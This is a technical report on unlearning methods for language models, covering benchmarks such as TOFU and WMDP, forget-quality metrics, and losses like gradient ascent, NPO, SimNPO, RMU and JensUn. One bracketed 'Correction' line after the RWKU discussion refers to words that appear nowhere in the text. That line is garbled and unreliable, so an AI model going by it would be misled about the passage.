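# Sequence-level, token-level and prompt-based unlearning in language models: what each removes and what each costs

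## What unlearning asks of a model and how success is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some part of its data. There are several reasons to want this for language models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, authors have sued over copyrighted text in training sets, and some developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning is difficult because a language model has no separate record of each page that an engineer could find and delete. What it learned from one page is spread over billions of weights, together with what it learned from all the others.

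The *forget set* contains the examples whose content the model should no longer show. The *retain set* contains the examples on which its behaviour should stay the same; in the textbook case, this is the rest of the training data. The *retrained model* is trained from the start without the forget set, and researchers judge unlearning against it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the aim as adjusting the original model until it behaves like the retrained one. When asked about a person absent from its training data, a retrained model says it doesn't know or guesses in fluent prose. A model that answers with gibberish therefore fails to meet the standard, even though its answers no longer contain the information it was meant to forget.

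Developers don't simply retrain the model without the unwanted data, mostly because of the cost. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a large model takes millions of dollars' worth of data and computing, while the typical request concerns a tiny fraction of the data. Requests also keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for removal 31 days apart. The GDPR sets a 30-day limit, so the developer has to finish the first removal before the second request arrives, and the two cannot share a training run. The data can also be hard to find, because one fact may have entered the model through many documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares the search for all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack.

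*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To remove data, the developer then has to retrain only the affected part. This guarantees removal, but only if the developer set up the training this way beforehand. For existing models that weren't trained this way, all the practical methods are approximations.

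### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{|a|} p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

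Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $a_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The ordinary training loss is the negative of that sum, usually divided by the length of the answer. The unlearning losses discussed below are built from the same terms, but differ in which terms they target and how strongly.

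Mirela Dostan is an invented novelist. Suppose a model has learned to answer the question "Where was Mirela Dostan born?" with "The author Mirela Dostan was born in the city of Lisbon, and that is where her life began." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the answer has 20 tokens. Only the eleventh, "Lisbon", reveals where she was born. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call such tokens *forget-specific*. The function words, punctuation and stock phrasing are *structural*, meaning that a model would produce them even if it had never seen the forget set.

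Sequence-level unlearning would change the weights to lower the probability of all 20 tokens, treating them equally. Token-level unlearning would also change the weights, but it would target "Lisbon" and mostly leave the other 19 alone. Prompt-based unlearning would keep the weights unchanged and alter the model's input or output, for instance by adding an instruction to decline.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model gives each structural token a probability of 0.95 and "Lisbon" 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of about 0.34. A retrained model might give the structural tokens the same probabilities but "Lisbon" only 0.002, which lowers the product to about 0.00075. The product would be the same if all 20 probabilities shrank in proportion, to roughly 0.7 each, but then "Lisbon" would still be the most likely word in its position and the model would be worse at ordinary English.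 Sequence probability alone therefore can't be used to distinguish the two outcomes. In practice, most methods add a second loss on the retain set, which counteracts the damage to ordinary English, so this arithmetic alone doesn't show which family of methods is better.

### Four benchmarks

The running example imitates TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues built around 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from a list of fixed attributes, including birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' professions. Without this list, GPT-4 had produced many authors born around 1975 and many book titles containing "echoes" and "whispers". Researchers first *fine-tune* a model on all 200 authors, giving it a short further round of training on this small dataset. They then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors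 (2, 10 or 20).

Since the facts in this design entered the model only through fine-tuning, anyone can make the retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on the retained authors alone. On the other three benchmarks, the comparison either takes more compute or isn't feasible. The design is somewhat artificial because the model learned these facts recently, from a single source and in a single wording. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation as part of the design.

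RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, tests the removal of facts that models learned in their original training. Its targets are 200 real public figures, the most popular by Wikipedia page views. The benchmark provides only the target's name, with no forget set or retain set, so methods usually have the model generate texts about the person and use those as the forget set. RWKU has 13,131 probes of the targets, of which 6,984 are adversarial (for example, questions in another language or inside a role-play), and another 11,379 probes of neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

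Researchers disagree about whether famous people are sensible targets for unlearning. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning, given how many documents mention them, and they expect real removal requests to come from people who appear in only a few. Jin and colleagues argue, in effect, that a test on newly taught facts is too easy. Both points seem fair, but they concern different uses. TOFU resembles a private person's removal request, while RWKU shows how a method handles knowledge the model has learned from many documents.

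[Correction: the last sentence above should begin "Both points seem fair, and they concern different uses"; the words "to me-free readers of the literature" are a slip and should be deleted.]

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests unlearning for safety rather than privacy. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that the published test does not reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues count 4,157 questions. Qiu and colleagues list 3,668, which fits the breakdown in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026): about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The forget set consists of research papers and other documents, and nobody can pick out a single dangerous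 token in a virology paper as one can pick out "Lisbon". Unlearning succeeds if accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing and the model keeps its other abilities.

MUSE tests the removal of long texts, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories, so a method has to remove the novels but keep the encyclopedia's facts about them. MUSE scores six things: word-for-word recall, factual recall, traces that reveal what was in the training data, performance on the retain set, how well a method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles successive requests. The score for traces is best near zero, because a model that assigns a forgotten passage an abnormally low probability reveals that the passage was in its training data, just as remembering it would.

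Researchers use TOFU more than the other three benchmarks. In the tables of Qiu and colleagues, 25 papers use TOFU, 14 use WMDP, 5 use MUSE and 2 use RWKU. Much of what the field believes about unlearning therefore comes from tests on TOFU's invented authors.

### What the scores mean

ROUGE-L recall tests forgetting by measuring how much of the original answer's wording reappears, in the same order, in the model's answer. It is misleading for wordy answers. If a model replaced "Lisbon" with "Oslo" in an 18-word answer and kept the other 17 words, it would score 0.94 even though it no longer gave the fact it was meant to forget.

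Maini and colleagues therefore built TOFU's main score on a *truth ratio*. They take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a$ in the same style ("Mirela Dostan's birthplace is Oslo"), and compute

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} p(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{p(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for length. The ratio is well below 1 if the model stores the birthplace and nearer to 1 if it doesn't.

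*Forget quality* compares these ratios between the unlearned and the retrained model. One computes the ratio for every question in the forget set under each model and plots the two cumulative distributions. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test converts the largest vertical gap between the curves into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A high value is good because it means the test finds no significant difference between the models; below 0.05, the difference counts as significant. A model that had learned all the authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, while *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 on the 1% split, where the maximum is 1.

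Because a p-value depends on sample size, the same score on two splits does not indicate equal success at unlearning. The 1% split has only 40 questions, while the 10% split has 400. By the test's formula, the gap between the curves becomes significant at about 0.30 on the small split but at about 0.10 on the large one. A model that outputs random words may also score well, as Maini and colleagues concede, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers.

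For that reason they report forget quality together with *model utility*, where higher is also better. Model utility combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall and a reversed truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single bad score lowers it sharply. Eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30. A fall in performance on anything outside the forget set is called *collateral loss*. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses a stricter test, evaluating on 400 retained questions that are kept out of the unlearning run.

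*Extraction strength* measures how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs at least the first $k$ of the answer's $|a|$ tokens, the score is $1 - k/|a|$. Before unlearning, the model gives the full Dostan answer from the question alone, so the score is 1. If it later needs the first 11 tokens, "Lisbon" included, the score is 0.45. The score should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set, though the example shows that predictable phrasing can keep the score up after the secret is gone. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) lists extraction strength among the probes of resistance to extraction.

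The most common test of general capability is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many branches of knowledge. Higher accuracy is better, and the score should be compared with the same model's score before unlearning. Jin and colleagues use the common setting of five worked examples before each question. MMLU can miss damage because a model may pick the right option and still write poor prose.

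Zhang and colleagues observed in 2024 that the field had no consensus on these measures, and the vocabulary has since become more confusing. Some later papers use "forget quality" for a score based on another language model's judgments of whether answers to paraphrased questions are correct. This report calls that score *judged forgetting*. It measures the fall in correct answers on the forget set, so higher is better. Unlike the original forget quality, it involves no retrained model or p-value, so the two scores are not comparable.

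### Three positions and four questions

Advocates of sequence-level unlearning argue that lowering the probability of the whole answer is safe if the loss weakens before it damages the model, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' Negative Preference Optimization. Advocates of token-level unlearning, including Yüce and colleagues, argue that the loss should target forget-specific tokens, because suppressing structural tokens removes no secrets and risks harming the model's general language. Advocates of prompt-based unlearning argue that unchanged weights cannot deteriorate, and that a *gate*, a classifier that decides whether a query concerns the forget set, can limit the intervention to the queries that need it.

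Sequence-level, token-level and prompt-based unlearning can be compared on four questions. The first is whether the damage comes from the choice of tokens or from the shape of the loss. The second is which family of methods best preserves general capability. The third is whether the model has lost the ability to produce the content (*removal*) or still has that ability but is prevented from using it (*suppression*). The fourth is what happens to knowledge close to the target, such as the birthplaces of the 198 authors the model was not meant to forget.

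## The case for acting on whole sequences

Sequence-level unlearning is based on the idea that if training raised the probability of an answer, running the training in reverse should lower it. Early methods removed the answer but also ruined the model. Advocates of the sequence-level approach attribute that damage to the loss function. They combine a penalty that fades once the answer has become unlikely with a second loss that preserves the rest of the model's behaviour, so the developer never has to decide which words contain the secret.

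### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training uses gradient descent. At each step the training program computes how the prediction loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient ascent* moves them in the opposite direction, using only the forget set. This is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

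where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ for the average over the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss has no minimum. However unlikely the answer becomes, making it less likely still counts as progress.

The gradient also doesn't shrink as the model forgets. At each position a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. When "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.9, gradient ascent therefore pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.1. When the probability has fallen to 0.002, the level in the hypothetical retrained model, the strength is 0.998. The push is about ten times stronger once the model has forgotten the birthplace, and it stays near 1 for the rest of the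 run. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier, in which each further step on a forgotten example moves the model by a roughly constant amount. Because a language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, these extra steps can also change its other output.

Zhang and colleagues call the result *catastrophic collapse*. On TOFU's 5% split, gradient ascent quickly drove model utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell too, and the model ended up writing gibberish. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step, then fell steeply. A developer could try to stop at the peak, but they found no pattern in when it comes. Measuring forget quality to find the peak would also require the retrained model, which a developer with a real removal request doesn't have.

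The same pattern appears with real facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Less Prominent Facts (LPF) from five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of the question, as judged by another language model. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, gradient ascent cut correct answers from 76% to zero on the forget set, but also from 60% to zero on the retain set. MMLU accuracy fell to 23.4%, slightly below chance.

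The problem with gradient ascent is that it has no way to stop, not that it is too weak. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares the effect of each method's gradients on the targeted data and finds a larger effect for gradient ascent than for its best-known successor, Negative Preference Optimization.

### The retain loss

The obvious remedy is to train on two things at once. Most methods now minimise a weighted sum

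$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

in which the second term is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Some methods instead penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities on the retain set have moved from those of the original model. Researchers call the combination of gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss *gradient difference*, or GradDiff.

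Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent helps, but the combined loss still has no minimum. The retain loss can't fall below zero, but the forget loss can fall indefinitely, so further training can always lower the sum by making the forgotten answers even less likely. In the LPF experiment, GradDiff left 2% of the forget set and kept retain accuracy at 47%, but the model's general answers were poor. Singh and colleagues had an automated judge compare them with the original model's answers, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good. GradDiff scored 0.22, largely because the model had started repeating single tokens.

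### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues found a forget loss with a lower limit in the literature on *preference optimization*, which developers use to make chat models more helpful. In that setting people compare two answers to a question, and training makes the model favour the answer they preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method of this kind, minimises

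$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a_w \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a_l \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_w$ is the preferred answer, $a_l$ is the rejected one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

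A forget set supplies rejected answers and no preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the term with $a_w$ and treat every answer in the forget set as rejected. With the constant in front doubled, this gives the loss for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

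At the start the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$, or about 13.9 for $\beta = 0.1$. As the answer becomes less likely, the ratio and the loss both approach zero, which is the lowest value the loss can take.

Gradient ascent is a limiting case of NPO. Let $R = \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$. When $\beta$ is very small, $\log(1 + e^{\beta R})$ is close to $\log 2 + \beta R/2$. Multiplying by NPO's factor of $2/\beta$ and subtracting the constant $(2/\beta)\log 2$ leaves $R$, which differs from the gradient ascent loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the weights. The 2 in $2/\beta$ cancels the 1/2 in the approximation, so the gradients of the two losses become the same as $\beta$ goes to 0.

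For larger $\beta$ the gradients differ by one factor. NPO multiplies the gradient of each example's log-probability by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the amount by which the answer's log-probability has fallen since the start. Under gradient ascent this factor is always 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO also starts at 1. The factor drops to about 0.24 when the log-probability has fallen by 20 and to about 0.013 when it has fallen by 50, at which point the example has almost no further influence on the weights. NPO is thus a *saturated loss*, meaning one whose pressure fades as the target's probability falls.

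How far $W$ fades depends on $\beta$, and nothing in the formula ties the fade to the retrained model. In the Dostan example, the answer's probability matches the retrained model's once "Lisbon" falls from 0.9 to 0.002 and the other words' probabilities stay the same, a drop of only 6.1 in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ would still be 0.70 at that point, so NPO would keep lowering the answer's probability at 70% of gradient ascent's strength. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ would be about 0.004. A developer who doesn't have the retrained model must find a good value of $\beta$ by trial.

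### One weight for twenty tokens

$W$ depends only on the probability of the whole answer, so, like sequence probability, it doesn't show which tokens became less likely. Suppose that the log-probability of the Dostan answer has fallen by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is 0.24 whether the log-probability of "Lisbon" alone fell by 20, leaving it with a probability of about two in a billion, or that of each of the 20 tokens fell by 1, leaving each with a probability of about a third. A token-wise version of NPO would distinguish the two cases because it would give each token its own weight.

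At the start of the run, most of the push falls on the structural tokens rather than the secret. By the $1 - p$ rule, "Lisbon", with a probability of 0.9, receives a push of 0.1, while each structural token, at 0.95, receives 0.05. The 19 structural tokens together receive 0.95, about nine tenths of the total. Yüce and colleagues object to sequence-level losses for this reason.

Advocates of the whole-sequence approach can answer that the retain loss corrects this. TOFU's retained authors were also born in cities, and the answers about them use much the same words. Whenever the forget loss lowers the probability of "was born in the city of", the retain loss raises it again. No retained answer puts "Lisbon" after Dostan's name, so nothing restores that. On this argument, the two losses together single out the secret, even though the forget loss alone doesn't distinguish it from the words around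 it. This depends on a retain set that shares the forget set's phrasing. TOFU provides an almost ideal one, with 3,600 retained question-answer pairs in the same style even on its 10% split, but a developer who has to remove a news archive from a general model may not have such a set.

### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO moves a model away from its starting point far more slowly than gradient ascent does. They prove it for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes with a single weighted sum. For a forget set of $n$ examples, a step size $\eta$ and $t$ steps, the distance from the starting weights grows as

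$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{C\eta t}{n}\right)$$

up to constant factors, with $C$ a further constant that depends on $\beta$ among other things. Gradient ascent drifts linearly with the number of steps and NPO only logarithmically.

The logarithm arises because NPO's steps shrink as an example's score falls. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the score by 1, so that it falls by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000. Under NPO, each step shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is how far the score has already fallen. Solving the corresponding differential equation gives $d = (1/\beta)\log(1 + \beta t)$ after $t$ steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score has fallen by about 24 after 100 steps and about 46 after 1,000, and it keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts.

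The theorem's conditions are fairly restrictive. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the examples are nearly orthogonal, so forgetting one barely affects the others, and that training uses no retain loss. Its distance measures only the change in the model's outputs on the forget examples, so the theorem supports the claim that gradient ascent overshoots on those examples but doesn't bound the damage to anything else.

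Zhang and colleagues ran a small simulation with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples drawn from random distributions. Nearly all the methods brought the model close to the retrained one on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, gradient ascent then moved the model further and further from the retrained one, with or without a retain loss. With NPO and a retain loss, that distance grew slowly and levelled off.

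### The 2024 results on TOFU

When Maini and colleagues published the TOFU benchmark, they tested four existing methods and concluded that none unlearned effectively. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the same benchmark, using Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, refusal training and several variants of each, averaging over five random seeds.

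On the 1% split, NPO came close to the maximum forget quality, and some of the older methods also exceeded 0.05. On the 5% split, only the NPO variants exceeded 0.05. On the 10% split, none of the older methods reached 0.05, and only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forget quality with well-preserved utility. The text also improved. When asked about a forgotten author, the model wrote a fluent sentence in the usual style but with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model would.

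The comparison plots each method at the epoch (one pass through the data) where its forget quality peaked. Finding that epoch requires a retrained model, so the scores are somewhat better than a developer could count on. Choosing the peak probably raises gradient ascent's scores more than NPO's, because NPO's forget quality reached a plateau after several epochs and stayed there.

On the 10% split, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility improved with more retain loss, as they expected. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, and fell only between 2 and 5. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them, so that together they produce what a retrained model would write. This finding fits the answer given above to the structural-token objection but doesn't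 prove that answer, because forget quality is a single number and doesn't show which tokens changed.

The best retain weight also depends on how much the model has to forget. When it had to forget 50% of the authors, forget quality was only about 0.001 with the default setting but exceeded 0.05 with a retain weight of 5. When it had to forget 90%, forget quality exceeded 0.05 with a weight of 12. Utility stayed above 0.55 with both of these weights.

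Model utility can stay high, however, even when a model loses much of what it was meant to retain. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 5% test on the same model, again averaging five runs. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79 and avoided collapse, with utility falling only from 0.62 to 0.57. Yet on the retained authors, ROUGE-L recall roughly halved, from 0.98 to 0.47, and the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.51. The composite utility score fell so little because the model did about as well as before on real authors and world facts, and because other components had been low from the start.

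### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues attribute part of NPO's problems to the reference model. At the start of training, the current model and the reference model are the same, so $W$ is close to 1 for every example, whatever its difficulty. NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent in the first epoch, and much of the utility loss happens then, before $W$ falls enough to prevent it.

The reference model also causes an imbalance between long and short answers. A long answer has many tokens, so its total log-probability can drop a lot with only a small change at each. Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set by answer length and found a forget quality of 0.81 for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half. They also argue that NPO gives too much weight to examples the model had barely memorised, which need little unlearning, and too little to those it had memorised well.

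Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a \mid q) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero, since larger values make the loss stricter and can speed up the loss of utility. The gradient weight becomes

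$$W' = \frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta/|a|}}{1 + p_\theta^{\beta/|a|}}$$

so the pressure now depends on how probable the average token of the answer is, and long answers receive less of it from the first step. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without a retain objective too. That is true of the formula above, but the full method of Fan and colleagues adds the usual retain loss.

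On the 5% split, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, against NPO's 0.79 and 0.57. The gap in forget quality is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks, because both scores are p-values far above 0.05, and beyond that point a higher one doesn't by itself show a closer match. The result is clearer on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, where both methods reduced factual recall of the novels to zero, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 67 to 48 under SimNPO and to 24 under NPO.

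SimNPO still has the blind spot described earlier. It divides the answer's log-probability by its length, and for the 20-token Dostan answer the result is the same whether the log-probability of "Lisbon" alone fell by 20 or that of every token fell by 1.

### Training the model to refuse

Unlike NPO and SimNPO, which only train the model to avoid certain answers, refusal training specifies what it should write instead. In the simplest form, the developer replaces each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" or a similar phrase and fine-tunes the model on the result with the ordinary prediction loss. A second form uses the full DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one.

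The drawback is over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained either way also tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. In the TOFU run by Fan and colleagues, "I don't know" training left the probability of correct answers about retained authors at 0.86, while ROUGE-L recall fell to 0.55. Widespread refusals would produce this gap, because the probability score measures how likely the correct answer is under the model when that answer is supplied, while ROUGE-L recall measures how much of it appears in the text the model generates.

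The two forms fail in different ways on RWKU's famous people. Singh and colleagues tried to remove ten of them at once from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion weights), and again required the model to fail on every paraphrase. Plain refusal training reduced the share of direct questions about the targets that the model could answer only from 79% to 75%. DPO reduced it to 42%, but accuracy on the neighbouring facts fell from 61% to 24%.

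### Disturbing the internal representations

The methods so far act on the probabilities of output tokens. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Li and colleagues introduced it with the WMDP benchmark, whose forget set contains no short answers to penalise.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out the standard form. Before unlearning, the developer draws a random direction $u$ and fixes a length $c$. Training then pushes the activations of all tokens in the forget text towards the single point $cu$ and holds the activations of retain tokens near their original values:

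$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - cu\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Later layers receive much the same meaningless input for every token of a dangerous text and can do little with it. The forget term is a squared distance to a fixed point, so it reaches a minimum and the pressure ends there.

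The direction can be chosen deliberately instead of at random. In one version of their paper, which calls the method CUT, Li and colleagues subtract the activations for the prompt "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it, and steer the model along the difference. They compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. With Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

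Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, although they had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose. The method worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because training on similar texts restored some of the unlearned material. This complicates the argument that a whole-sequence loss can target the secret if the retain set closely matches the forget set. That argument may hold for short answers in a common template but fail for long technical documents, where harmless and dangerous passages share much of their content.

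### A bounded loss with a gentle start

JensUn, by Singh and colleagues, combines a refusal target with a loss that is weak at both ends of the run. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

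The Jensen-Shannon divergence used in JensUn never exceeds $\log 2$, whereas KL divergence can grow without limit. For each forget question, JensUn repeats "No idea" to match the length of the original answer and trains the model towards this target token by token. On the retain set, it penalises any departure from the original model's output probabilities, so the model has nothing new to learn there.

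The important difference lies in the first steps. Let $s$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$2(1 - s) \ \text{ for KL divergence,} \qquad s(1 - s)\log\frac{1 + s}{s} \ \text{ for JSD}$$

Before unlearning, a model that knows the answer gives the refusal almost no probability. When that probability, $s$, is 0.001, the KL gradient is 1.998, nearly its maximum, and the JSD gradient is 0.007. The retain gradient starts at zero under either loss because the model hasn't yet moved. Training with KL divergence therefore begins with a large forget gradient and no retain gradient to oppose it, while under JSD the two grow together. The JSD gradient is largest when $s$ is around 0.3 and shrinks as the refusal becomes certain.

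The LPF results fit this explanation. The KL-divergence version retained 1% of the forget set, and the JSD version, JensUn, retained none. In the comparison with the original model's answers, where 0.5 is ideal, the KL version scored 0.36 and JensUn 0.48. NPO retained 6% and scored 0.27. The KL version and JensUn both act on every token of the answer, so the choice of tokens can't explain the gap between their scores. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also supports this explanation. On TOFU, it replaced gradient ascent with a different forget loss, IHL, and largely kept model utility.

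JensUn teaches a fixed refusal, so it might over-refuse, as other refusal training does. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 answers to related questions that the model should still answer, and 4.2% were refusals or degenerate text. Accuracy on the LPF retain set fell from 60% to 56%.

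## The case for acting only on the tokens that carry the content

Advocates of token-level unlearning attribute much of the collateral damage to penalising structural tokens, which the model also needs to answer questions about other people. If they are right, a developer can avoid most of the damage by penalising only the tokens specific to the content being forgotten, though these are difficult to identify.

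### A weight for each token

Most of the token-level methods use some version of the same loss, which gives every token of a forget example its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, w) = \lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\right] + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on the $i$-th token and $w_i$ is its weight. With gradient ascent, $\ell_i$ is $\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$. If every weight is 1, the sum is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sequence-level loss. If the weight is 1 for "Lisbon" and 0 for the other 19 tokens, the forget loss pushes down only the probability of the birthplace. This removes the initial push on structural tokens, which accounts for 0.95 of the total of 1.05.

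The correspondence is looser for NPO. Wu and Zhou (2026) state in *Unlearning What Matters* that weights of 1 give back the original objectives, but their version of NPO compares each token with the reference model separately, while published NPO compares whole answers. In the earlier example, where the log-probability of the Dostan answer falls by 20, published NPO gives every token a weight of 0.24. If the whole fall was on "Lisbon", the token-wise version gives "Lisbon" a weight of 0.24 and leaves the other tokens at 1. If each token fell by 1, it gives every token a weight of 0.95. Replacing published NPO with a token-selective version can therefore change both which tokens the loss penalises and how the pressure on each one weakens.

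### Where two models disagree

One way to find forget-specific tokens is to compare a model trained on the forget set with one that wasn't. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called *Selective Unlearning*. Its basic form trains one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set, then selects a token when the probabilities they assign to it differ by more than a threshold. If the first assistant assigns "Lisbon" a probability of 0.9 and the second assigns it 0.002, the difference is 0.898. Both assign "born" about the same probability, so the method does not select it.

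The method then applies gradient ascent to a window of five tokens centred on each selected one, because in early trials this helped to remove the whole phrase. The window around "Lisbon" also covers "city", "of", the comma and "and", so four of the five penalised tokens are structural. At the start, these four receive two thirds of the gradient, which is still a much smaller share than structural tokens receive under a sequence-level loss.

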